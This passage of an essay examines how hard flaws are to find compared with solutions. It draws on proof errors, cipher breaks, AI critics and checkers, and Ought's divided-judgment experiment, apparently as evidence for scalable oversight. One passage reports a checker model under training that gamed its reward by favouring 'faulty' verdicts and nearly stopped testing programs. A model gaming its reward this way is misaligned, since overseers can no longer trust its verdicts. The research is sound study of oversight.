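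Several more cases come from group theory. *Groups* are the algebraic structures that describe symmetry. The classification of the finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, and its proof runs to thousands of pages. *Rebuilding a Field's Open-Problem Catalog from the Literature* (2026) reports that an attempt to formalise the classification produced a counterexample to a step in a 1986 argument: PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements. The counterexample is local in Lakatos's sense, since it refutes the step but not the theorem.

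Another error was in a standard German textbook from 1967. One of its theorems lists all the subgroups of each group in a family, and *FormaTheoria* (2026) found that the printed conditions have a division in the wrong place. As a result, the list for PSL₂(9), the group in the family with 360 elements, leaves out a six-element subgroup, the symmetries of an equilateral triangle. Anyone who knows the subject can confirm this in minutes. Many readers probably used the correct version from memory without noticing that the book had a different one.

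*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) found a misprint in a theorem behind a famous result about quantum computing. The printed theorem requires a quantity *k* to be at least *md*, but a later stage of the proof works only if *k* is at least 400*md*. The conclusion did not change under the stricter condition.

Zheng (2026), in *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit*, examined the computer calculations behind a proof in mathematical analysis that a leading journal published in 2025. Zheng found 11 defects that affect the proof and gave exact counterexamples to several of the bounds in the code. The theorem may well be true, but the published calculations don't prove it, and Zheng is preparing a different proof.

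Sometimes formalising catches a flaw almost at once. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had AI models write an exposition of a piece of algebra and gave it to a company with a formalising tool the day before a workshop. By his account, quoted in *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, the company had an explicit counterexample to one of the exposition's claims by the workshop's first day.

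### AI answers to Erdős's problems

AI systems now produce proposed proofs much faster than mathematicians can read them. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published attempt to sort them by hand. The team ran an AI system on 700 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that an online database listed as open. The number of answers shrank as follows.

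| Stage | Answers left |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| The AI verifier found the answer promising | 212 |
| People kept the answer after a quick look | 27 |
| Experts judged the answer correct and to the point | 13 |
| The solution seemed to be new | 5 |

Graders reached a definite grade for 200 of the 212 answers. They judged 137 flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 meaningfully answered the question. The other 50 were valid under a reading of the problem that missed its point.

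If all 488 answers the verifier rejected were flawed, it accepted 137 of 625 flawed answers, a false acceptance rate of roughly 22%. Some of the rejected answers may have been sound, which would make the rate slightly higher. This kind of verifier is useful for reducing the number of candidates, but more than two thirds of the graded answers it accepted were wrong.

The slowest part for the human reviewers was working out what Erdős had meant and whether someone had already solved the problem, not finding a bad step. Eight of the 13 successes already had solutions in the literature, and Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had stayed "open" because they were obscure, not because they were hard. Jiang and colleagues warn against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for solving open problems.

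*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) avoided most of the reviewing by requiring formal proofs, so no expert had to search wrong answers for errors. It chose 68 open Erdős problems in advance for their interest and difficulty, and allowed $300 for each attempt. The newest model solved some of them, and 63 remained open. Since 3% of attempts succeeded, a solution cost about $10,000 on average.

### A sign error in 722 manuscripts

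On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes that ranged from repaired proofs to a corrected citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that such a cascade was not surprising and that more errors would probably emerge.

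This flaw was public for less than a day. Confirming a wrong sign usually takes minutes. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small share, but a day is too short to conclude much about the other manuscripts, since the errors people find first are likely to be the easiest to find.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI tool for checking proofs, examined eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions survived revision, so the mistakes were all local in Lakatos's sense.

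The same work includes a case in which one flaw obscured another. An AI model drafted a proof of a conjecture in algebra, and a second AI reviewed it and found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found a major error. The model repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews found no problems. OSVerify then found another error that broke the repaired proof. The four clean reviews had provided very little assurance, perhaps because similar models tend to overlook the same things.

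Some of these errors may resemble Kempe's. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) describes an AI proof about smoothing a surface with corners. The model correctly showed how to smooth the surface near each corner, but never checked that the smoothed pieces fitted together. Kempe similarly failed to check that his two colour swaps worked together. An evaluator who inspects the steps one by one can approve them all and miss this kind of mistake.

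They also examined eight proofs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model, and found that each relied on at least one important claim that the model gave no argument for. In one proof, the model called the claim "a fundamental result" of the field, although it was false and was exactly what the question was about. An automatic search for phrases like this, with a second model judging the hits, caught the problem in four of the eight proofs. The other four had no such phrase around the unsupported claim. For example, one applied a real theorem where its conditions did not hold.

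### A flaw that was not there

A claim to have found a flaw can also be wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI published proofs of ten results. One is a theorem about two players who share entangled quantum particles but cannot communicate, and who play many rounds of a game at once. It implies that their chance of winning every round shrinks exponentially as the number of rounds grows.

One lemma in the proof picks rounds one at a time. It assumes that, given that the players have won every round picked so far, their average chance of losing a remaining round is greater than some number δ. If δ is 0.1, there must be a remaining round that they lose more than a tenth of the time, and picking it lowers their chance of having won every picked round by more than a tenth.

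Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki published a note that month objecting that the condition was the wrong way round, but the manuscript was right. It used a bar over a symbol to mean "not", and the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar. In the version they analysed, the condition therefore concerned the average chance of *winning*. The argument would fail under that condition, because players certain to win every round would meet it and their chance of winning everything would never fall.

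In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe withdrawing an objection after looking at the typeset page. Their counterexample was valid, but it applied to a formula that OpenAI had not written. They recommend that reviewers check objections against the original source. Confirming a flaw therefore means checking both that the counterexample works and that it applies to the actual proposal. The second check is easy to forget because it is usually trivial.

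Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 assessments of the ten results and found no confirmed substantive error in any main result. They took part in the reviewing, and they stress that the assessments differ in depth. For one result, a reviewer found some passages too compressed to verify. Sienicki and Sienicki classify that result as "verification incomplete", which seems more useful than passing a result because it has no known flaw.

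Henry Yuen, who in 2016 had proved a weaker version of the theorem about entangled players, thought that checking the calculations might take an afternoon. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) added that this would not explain why anyone would think of the approach, which starts from an unexplained leap of intuition. The case is close to the arrangement in which a solution is proposed by insight and evaluated in small steps, and here the evaluation looked quick. *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy* (2026) has since approached the theorem by another route.

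Between March and August 2026, Jin and colleagues counted 510 named open problems that authors described as fully resolved in papers with substantial AI involvement. Nobody had independently verified those descriptions for the count. Even at one proof per working afternoon, one expert would need about two years to check them all, and no single expert knows all the fields involved.

### Ciphers that survived until someone broke them

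Cryptographers evaluate a design largely by trying to break it. The designer's own attempts aren't enough because, as the security researcher Bruce Schneier has often pointed out, anyone can design a cipher that they can't break themselves. Designers can sometimes prove that breaking a cipher is as hard as solving some mathematical problem, but confidence that the problem is hard comes from years of failed attempts to solve it.

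SIKE was a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to resist quantum computers and based on a 2011 proposal. In July 2022 the US standards institute NIST kept SIKE in its competition for new standards. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a secret key in about an hour on a single processor core. Others could confirm the flaw by running the attack and testing the key, and SIKE's designers soon accepted that it was insecure.

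The attack on SIKE used a theorem about curves that Ernst Kani published in 1997, fourteen years before the original proposal, so the main ingredient for finding the flaw was available throughout the eleven years of scrutiny. Cryptographers looked hard, and Microsoft offered prizes for breaking small versions, but hardly anyone who knew that area of pure mathematics was thinking about SIKE. This case supports premise 4 better than most of the mathematical cases do, because a motivated community was searching the whole time.

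The attack on HAWK took much less expert time. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which show who sent a message. It had survived two years of expert review, and nobody had deployed it yet. Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For a key with a nominal strength of 128 bits, this reduces an attacker's work from about 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁶⁴. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), so confirming the flaw took no more than a day.

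The 60 hours cover only the search that succeeded, so comparing them with the much longer time it takes to design a signature scheme may overstate how much easier it is to find a flaw. Evaluating HAWK also included the two years in which experts found nothing, and before the attack nobody could have known that another 60 hours would be enough. If HAWK had been sound, the same 60 hours would have turned up no flaw and added little certainty that it was sound.

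On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, had confirmed that the discovery is valid, new and relevant to algorithms now in use.

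People outside this small circle cannot confirm the flaw themselves because publishing the evidence would help attackers, not because the flaw is difficult to confirm. They have to rely on the agency and on the fact that two companies reached similar findings separately. Until someone names the algorithms, they also cannot tell how long the weaknesses had gone unnoticed.

### Why famous flaws are a misleading sample

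In most of these cases the flaw took years to find and minutes or days to confirm. That fits Christiano's view that a flaw is usually easy to recognise once someone points it out, though Simpson's counterexample is the main exception. The searches were long for different reasons. Finding the flaw took an idea in Kempe's case, mostly a computer in Pólya's, someone with knowledge from another field in SIKE's, and a reader who did not take the lemma on trust in Voevodsky's. So only some of the delays are evidence that finding a flaw takes as much insight as discovery.

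Several people found flaws while using a result rather than reviewing it. Voevodsky was preparing lectures, and Chambert-Loir was translating a proof for a computer. Using a result in detail may be a better way to search for mistakes than reading it with a general intention to find them, because each use depends on a particular step being correct.

Books and articles mostly cover flaws that lasted. Suppose mathematicians write 1,000 flawed proofs, colleagues and referees catch 990 within a month, and the other ten stand for decades. A history of mathematical errors would probably describe some of those ten and none of the 990, and its readers would conclude that flaws are very hard to find. The same applies to ciphers, since few people hear about a design that somebody breaks in its first week.

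*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems from one of the most selective journals in mathematics. AI audits of the formal versions showed that seven of the 50 papers had left out an assumption without which the theorem was false as written. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, and a specialist would supply them without thinking. The audits checked the statements but not the proofs, so they could have missed deeper flaws.

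Any list of known flaws also leaves out the hardest ones, because a flaw can be listed only after someone has found it. In 2021, any list of famous mistakes would have included Kempe's error but not the flaw in SIKE, because SIKE was still considered a promising design.

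## How well language models find flaws

An experiment can avoid the bias in lists of famous errors by giving a checker proposals with known flaws and counting the flaws it misses. Researchers have run many such experiments on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The same model can solve a problem, look for a flaw in someone else's solution, and judge whether an alleged flaw is real, which makes the three tasks easier to compare.

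### Early experiments with model critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. Paid readers then looked for flaws in summaries. Those who could see eight critiques from a model found about 50% more flaws than those who could not.

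Some of that increase might have come from readers accepting bad critiques. To check this, writers planted a flaw in some of the summaries. Readers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The share of readers' criticisms that the writer considered valid hardly changed, at 73% without the critiques and 71% with them.

Saunders and colleagues also compared three abilities on a single scale. The model writes two answers to a question, and one is chosen by one of three methods.

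1. Generating: pick one of the two at random.
2. Judging: the model rates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the better-rated answer wins.
3. Critiquing: the model writes a critique of each answer, a person decides whether each critique is valid and how serious it is, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

If half of a model's answers are right, a random pick is right 50% of the time, and a perfect choice between two independent answers is right 75% of the time. A model that scores higher at judging than at critiquing can tell that something is wrong without being able to point to a flaw a person can confirm.

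Judging and critiquing both beat random choice, except on tasks that a model could not do at all. Judging did better than critiquing on summaries and on a version of SAT, while critiquing did better on adding six-digit numbers and on reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap between judging and critiquing did not narrow with larger models. The models may have detected flaws that they did not state in their critiques, but a model can also judge well by using irrelevant clues, such as the style of a writer whose summaries tend to be poor.

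One limitation they noted is that evaluation is not always easier than generation. For example, to evaluate a plan for climate change, we might need to answer hard economic questions, which might depend on predictions about the climate.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code. Contractors planted bugs in programs written by ChatGPT and were asked to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

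The critic also examined ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". People who read its critiques agreed that 24% of the answers it flagged deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers that it had flagged. People also had to read the roughly three quarters of its reports that did not lead to a much lower rating.

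McAleese and colleagues found that critics that reported more problems caught more real bugs but also reported more nonexistent ones. A contractor working with CriticGPT caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

### Breaking faulty programs

A computer can confirm many flaws in code without a human reviewer. REFUTE, a 2025 test, contains 324 incorrect programs that people had submitted to the contest site Codeforces. A model receives a problem and one of the incorrect programs, and must write code that prints an input on which the program fails. A computer then checks the input.

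The best model in the original tests, OpenAI's o3-mini, broke fewer than 9% of the programs, even though it could run code. Its contest rating suggests it could have solved up to 48% of the problems from scratch. This supports premise 4, especially since the model was told that each program had a flaw, which an evaluator normally doesn't know. But the 48% is an estimate, and the researchers had removed programs whose flaws were easy to find by random testing.

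Newer models do far better on similar tests. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two collections of programs, one of which includes 1,046 that passed a contest site's standard tests but failed on an input another user constructed. Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67% of these hard cases, and the best model broke 77%. Across both collections, the two models broke 76% and 82%. REFUTE used different programs, but the change of test probably doesn't explain all of the rise from under 9% to about 80%.

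Much of this ability seems to come from explicit reasoning. In a similar test, *CodeHacker* (2026) found that switching off DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning cut its success rate at breaking programs by more than half, to 24%.

A model can also call a program faulty without finding the fault. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, called 88% of the 1,046 hard cases faulty but broke only 11% of them. Its results on the other collection show that it was largely guessing. A third of the programs there are correct, so calling every program faulty would be right about 67% of the time, and the model was right 65% of the time on the harder problems. When Deng and colleagues let it run code, it called fewer of the 1,046 programs faulty (67%) but broke nearly three times as many (31%).

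They then trained the model to find flaws, at first rewarding it only for correct verdicts. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the model could earn a good reward by favouring the verdict "faulty". It almost stopped testing the programs, going from about five code runs per program to less than one.

They therefore made three quarters of the reward for faulty programs depend on producing an input that broke the program. This raised the success rate across both collections from 41% to 63%. A failed search does not prove that a program is correct, so they gave the model the full reward for accepting any program that passed the official tests. In at least two cases, the model broke a program that had passed those tests.

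Three competitive programmers also read 400 of the trained model's explanations. The model had produced a working counterexample in 72% of the cases where its explanation was correct and 10% of those where it was wrong or empty. So it sometimes identified a bug but couldn't construct an input that triggered it, and occasionally found a failing input without correctly explaining the bug.

*VIBEPASS* (2026), a test with 173 examples of subtly flawed code written by models, requires both an input that exposes the flaw and the correct output for that input. A model therefore has to solve the problem for at least that one input before it can report the flaw.

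An explanation of a flaw can be more useful than a score alone. On the six problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, Deng and colleagues had another model revise its programs using either the trained checker's reports or the official judge's scores. The expected total was 385 points with the reports, above the 361 required for a gold medal, and 335 with the scores. The comparison somewhat favors the reports, because each query to the official judge used one of the 50 submissions allowed per problem, while the checker's reviews used none.

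### Checking advanced proofs

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) measures proving and checking separately. We can't test a proof in ordinary language by running it on an input, so experts with doctoral-level training examined the proofs that AI models wrote.

The proving part has 245 problems, 200 at undergraduate level and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. An automatic checker, trained on experts' judgments, grades the proofs. The checking part has 888 proofs, each with an expert verdict and a list of its errors. The experts read every proof to the end because the first mistake is often easy to repair, while a later one may invalidate the whole argument.

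In the checking test, a model has to give a verdict and its reasons. Kong and colleagues scored the verdict alone, then scored the answers again, this time also requiring the reasons to match the experts' analysis. All figures below are percentages.

| Model | Undergraduate problems proved | Qualifying-exam problems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
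|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 64.5 | 48.9 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 40.0 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 40.0 | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.5 | 17.8 | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 2.2 | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 |

The proving and checking columns are not directly comparable, because tossing a coin would reject about half of the invalid proofs but would never prove a theorem. Claude Opus 4.8 was one of the best models at writing proofs but did worse than a coin toss at rejecting flawed ones. It accepted most proofs, including 62% of the invalid ones.

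GPT-5.5-xhigh (GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting) had the best proof scores. It rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but gave the right reason for only 55.1% of them, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. That matters little to someone who only wants to discard bad proofs, but someone trying to repair a proof could change the wrong line. To detect these faulty explanations, a test needs to record where the flaws are, as *FindTheFlaws* (2025) does in five sets of solutions annotated by experts.

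GPT-5.5-xhigh was also too strict. It rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of them it treated something harmless, such as leaving out a detail that mathematicians usually omit, as a serious error. Of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted, two thirds contained faulty reasoning, such as a circular argument, and another 22% were incomplete or referred wrongly to earlier steps. Incompleteness and wrong references accounted for only 2 of its 94 failures when it wrote proofs itself, so avoiding a kind of mistake is apparently a different skill from noticing it in someone else's work.

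Models that were better at proving also tended to be better at finding flaws. On 31 qualifying-exam problems that appear in both parts of the benchmark, the rank correlation across eleven models between proving and rejecting invalid proofs for the right reason was 0.78, where 1 would mean that both skills rank the models in the same order. But better provers also tended to reject more valid proofs (the correlation between proving and accepting valid proofs was −0.49). The correlation between proving and a score that combines accepting valid proofs with rejecting invalid ones was only 0.21.

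Recognising a flaw with an expert's notes at hand was much easier than finding it. Kong and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, the weakest prover in the table, to compare the models' reasons with the experts' analysis. It agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time, but on its own it rejected only 32% of invalid proofs for the right reason. However, comparing an explanation with trusted notes is easier than confirming a flaw from the proof alone.

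Stronger models have appeared since, but they still miss some flaws. In October 2026, *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and three Claude models (Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on 200 proofs, half of them flawed. The models had to label every step as correct up to the first error and incorrect from there on. Each model got every label right on between 72% and 80% of the proofs. On a separate collection of olympiad proofs, the models only had to decide whether a proof was fully correct, and the average of their accuracy on correct proofs and their accuracy on incorrect ones was between 81% and 85%. These tests differ too much from the July benchmark to show how much the models have improved.

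### When most proposals are flawed

Suppose a proposer writes 100 proofs, of which 10 are sound, and GPT-5.5-xhigh checks each proof once at the rates in the table.

- It accepts 78.9% of the 10 sound proofs, or about 8.
- It accepts the remaining 26.7% of the 90 flawed proofs, or about 24.

Only about 8 of the 32 accepted proofs are sound, even though the checker correctly judges roughly three quarters of the sound proofs and three quarters of the flawed ones. If 50 of the 100 proofs had been sound, the same checker would have accepted about 39 sound proofs and 13 flawed ones, so three quarters of the accepted proofs would have been sound. The low share of sound candidates is one reason experts found so many errors in the answers to Erdős's problems that an AI verifier had accepted.

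One response is to make the checker stricter. Deng and colleagues tried an extra penalty for accepting faulty programs. On harder problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 78% to 81%, but the share of correct programs that the checker accepted fell from 77% to 63%. They decided not to use the penalty.

### Asking the same question eight times

Another response is to check each proof several times and accept it only if it passes every check. Kong and colleagues' automatic checker ran eight checks per proof.

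If the errors in different checks were independent, requiring a proof to pass eight checks would remove almost every flawed proof, but also most sound ones. GPT-5.5-xhigh would pass a flawed proof eight times in a row with probability 0.267⁸, or about 1 in 39,000, and a sound one with probability 0.789⁸, or about 15%. Of the original 100 proofs, about 1.5 sound ones and almost no flawed ones would get through, so we could trust those that remained.

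Kong and colleagues reported how their own checker performed with one check and with eight. The table shows what those rates would give for the same 100 proofs, and what we would expect if the errors were independent.

| Method | Sound proofs accepted (of 10) | Flawed proofs accepted (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 8.1 | 20.7 |
| Eight checks, if errors were independent | 1.9 | 0.0007 |
| Eight checks, at the measured rates | 7.9 | 13.5 |

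The seven extra checks caught only about a third of the flawed proofs that a single check would have let through. The test used 94 proofs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the extra checks caught far fewer flawed proofs than they would have if the checks' errors were independent.

The likely reason is that the checks tend to miss the same flaws. A model that can't recall one of a theorem's conditions will probably approve a misuse of that theorem every time it reads the proof. Repetition helps with flaws that the model detects on some readings but not others. Because the checks are correlated, a sound proof that passes once will also usually pass again, which explains why the eight checks rejected so few sound proofs.

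Using different models should help if they miss different flaws. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, needed many proofs with reliable verdicts to train a checker. They collected five verdicts on each proof from three models and kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. People then checked samples from 30 batches, each containing proofs from one source, written by one model with one method. Yang and colleagues discarded 12 of the batches because the unanimous verdicts disagreed with the human ones too often. In the other 18, the unanimous verdicts matched the human ones 94.3% of the time. Agreement between models was therefore useful evidence for some kinds of proof but not for others, and human checks were needed to find out which.

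The four newer models that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested also made many of the same mistakes. Each mislabelled between 20% and 28% of the 200 proofs. If their errors were independent, we would expect all four to mislabel the same proof less than once, but they did so on 26 proofs.

Some of those cases may not be blind spots, because some of the labels may be wrong. A model wrote each step of a proof in both ordinary language and Lean. When Lean rejected a step, a second model labelled the fault as either in the mathematics or only in the Lean code. In an audit of such labels, Claude Opus 5 checked 30 supposedly wrong steps from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error and judged 13 in each class to be sound. Claude Opus 5 is also one of the four models tested, so the audit may share any blind spot it has.

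### Differences in training and in the choice of tests

When a model can solve more problems than it can check, this may be because it has had more practice at solving. If a problem has a known numerical answer, a developer can automatically reward a model for reaching it. Rewarding a model for judging a proof is harder, because someone has to establish whether the proof is valid.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues directly tested the effect of training. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on different material for the same number of steps.

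| Training | Proofs labelled perfectly |
|---|---|
| None | 48.2% |
| Solving problems with a known final answer | 48.3% |
| Checking solutions labelled by people | 60.3% |
| Checking proofs labelled with Lean's help | 74.7% |

Training the small model to check solutions brought it up to the level of much larger ones on this test, whereas training it to solve problems made no difference to its checking. The model trained to check still trailed the larger models on olympiad proofs, scoring 66% compared with their 81–85%, and on one other test the version trained on human labels outperformed it.

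Yang and colleagues also improved a larger model's accuracy from 72.5% to 82.4% by training it to check proofs. Their smallest trained checker was right 76.8% of the time overall, but their breakdown by error type implies that it still accepted about 43% of the flawed proofs. Training narrows the gap between solving and checking, but these experiments do not show that training would close the gap.

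The choice of test cases also makes checking look harder. REFUTE leaves out bugs that random testing would expose, and for CriticGPT, contractors planted bugs that an earlier critic had trouble finding. Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which a model gave conflicting verdicts when asked repeatedly, and dropped those that were easy to judge. These are sensible ways to build a demanding test, but the resulting scores do not measure how often a checker misses an ordinary flaw.

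Suppose a checker sees 1,000 flawed proofs. It always catches the error in 900 of them and has a 50% chance of catching it in each of the other 100, so its false acceptance rate is 5%. If researchers build a test from only those 100 harder proofs, they will measure a rate of 50% for the same checker. The calculation with 100 candidate proofs may therefore be too pessimistic for typical flawed proofs, but it would be about right for an adversary who submits only plausible flawed proofs.

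Deng and colleagues also tested their trained checker under conditions closer to ordinary use, where it chose among programs that nobody had selected for being deceptive. Another model wrote 64 programs for each problem in a standard coding test. A program picked at random was right 66.2% of the time, and one picked by the checker was right 82.6% of the time, or 84.6% with eight checks per program. Even a perfect checker could have reached only 86.3%, because for some problems none of the 64 programs was right. The checker achieved most of the possible improvement even though it is about the same size as the model that wrote the programs. Its task was easier than deciding whether one particular program is correct, though, because it could pass over any program it was unsure about.

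## Dividing the search among people who each see a small part

The checkers in those experiments read a whole program or proof. In an amplification scheme no helper has time for that, so the search for flaws has to be divided like any other task. How well this works depends on where the flaw is in the candidate solution, which might be a 100-line plan for a school trip.

- **Inside one step.** A line has the coach leaving at 25:00. Anyone who reads that line can see the mistake.
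- **In how steps combine.** One line books a coach with 50 seats, and another puts the number of pupils at 54. Each line is fine by itself.
- **An omission.** Nobody has booked a coach home. No line contains the mistake, because the mistake is that a line is missing.

If 100 helpers read one line each, they will catch the impossible departure time and probably nothing else. Each colour swap in Kempe's proof was safe on its own, and the flaw was in how the steps combined. The olympiad theorem was missing its converse, which no helper could notice from a single line.

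A proof assistant can check a proof line by line because its format requires every line to list all the earlier results it relies on, so a bad combination or a missing assumption makes a specific line invalid. A plan for a school trip doesn't have to list what each part relies on, so a flaw may not show up in any single part.

### How many combinations there are

A 100-line plan has 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs of lines that could clash, and 100 × 99 × 98/6 = 161,700 triples. The table shows how long checking them all would take at 15 minutes per check, and how many false alarms to expect in a sound plan if helpers wrongly object in 1% of checks.

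| Lines seen together | Checks | Working time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 25 hours | 1 |
| 2 | 4,950 | about 1,240 hours | about 50 |
| 3 | 161,700 | about 40,400 hours | about 1,620 |

The false alarms matter if one objection is enough to reject a plan. A sound plan would pass all 100 single checks only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and almost never pass all the pairs. So somebody also has to confirm or dismiss each objection.

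Some flaws involve far more than three parts. Suppose 99 people sit in a circle, each wearing a red or blue hat, and 99 rules each require one pair of neighbours to wear different colours. The rules can't all hold, because the colours would have to alternate all the way round and 99 is odd. But any 98 of them can hold together, so a helper who sees all but one of the rules will find nothing wrong.

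The same flaw is easy to find when the search is divided so that each helper reads only two short statements. The first helper reads that persons 1 and 2 must differ and that 2 and 3 must differ, and reports that 1 and 3 must match. The next helper reads this report and the rule for 3 and 4, and reports that 1 and 4 must differ. After 97 reports we learn that 1 and 99 must match, and a last helper notices that this contradicts the rule for those two neighbours.

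But whoever set up this chain had to see that the rules form a circle and that "match or differ" was the one fact worth passing on. Someone who has seen that much could just count the people. The helpers supply labour, but choosing what to show them together takes the insight. When the flaw is an omission, there is no list of combinations to choose from, so someone has to think of what the plan should contain. A checklist from earlier trips would help, mostly because it would include things other people forgot, such as booking the coach home.

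### Ought's experiment with film reviews

Ought tried this kind of division on people in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). The procedure was as follows.

1. An expert reads a whole review by the film critic Roger Ebert and writes a claim about it. The expert must be at least 90% confident that the claim is true, or equally confident that it is false.
2. The expert builds a *claim tree*, in which subclaims support the claim and quotations from the review support each subclaim. False claims get a tree too.
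3. A second expert adds quotations that are meant to undermine the steps.
4. Each judge sees one step without the others, and estimates how likely its conclusion is to be true given the evidence for it. Judges of the top step assume that the subclaims are true.
5. The claim passes only if every step passes, so one weak step sinks it.

Each tree came in three versions. Depth 0 was the bare claim, depth 1 supported it directly with quotations, and depth 2 added subclaims between the claim and the quotations. The analysis covered 2,722 judgments and 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. A depth-2 tree had about four steps, and at least four people judged each step.

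Ought combined several estimates into one verdict by choosing a percentile and a threshold. A low percentile lets the most sceptical judges decide. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that were accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
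|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 91% | 42% | 69% |

(The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to all 51 trees that Ought built, including two that it left out of the main analysis.)

These figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought picked the percentile and threshold after seeing the data. For each depth, it looked for the settings that gave the highest recall with a precision above 80%. In the top row, for example, judges at depth 0 had no evidence, and when they had to guess, they were right about only 20 of the 51 claims. The precision is still 100%, because the chosen setting accepted just two claims and both happened to be true.

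At depth 2, the chosen setting relied almost entirely on the most sceptical judge of each step. When Ought used the median judge and a threshold of 75% instead, precision fell to 60% and accuracy to 55%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. The results don't show that a second layer helps, since depth 2 did only slightly better than depth 1 and some of its judges saw more text.

The errors are more informative than the totals. Under a more lenient setting that Ought used to study them, 9 of the 25 false claims passed, and in eight of those nine cases the judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The four subclaims were that the reviewer

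- emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history,
- emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism,
- describes its politically charged reception, and
- is excited that it is spreading despite the ban.

None of this shows that the reviewer was glad about the *political statement*, although it all sounds like support. The reviewer was pleased with the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no quotation could express the difference.

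I don't think the division of labour caused this failure, because the judge of the top step could see the claim and all four subclaims. One sentence of explanation from the second expert might have been enough to reveal the omission. Ought suggested allowing such explanations but had not tried them. The example shows that people easily miss an omission even in a few lines.

In another tree, splitting up the text did cause the problem. The claim was that a film features high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats". Remarks elsewhere in the review suggest that they are older. One activist, for instance, is a college graduate. Anyone who had read the whole review would have known the claim was wrong, but the second expert had only 200 characters for a rebuttal, and a review can run to 5,000.

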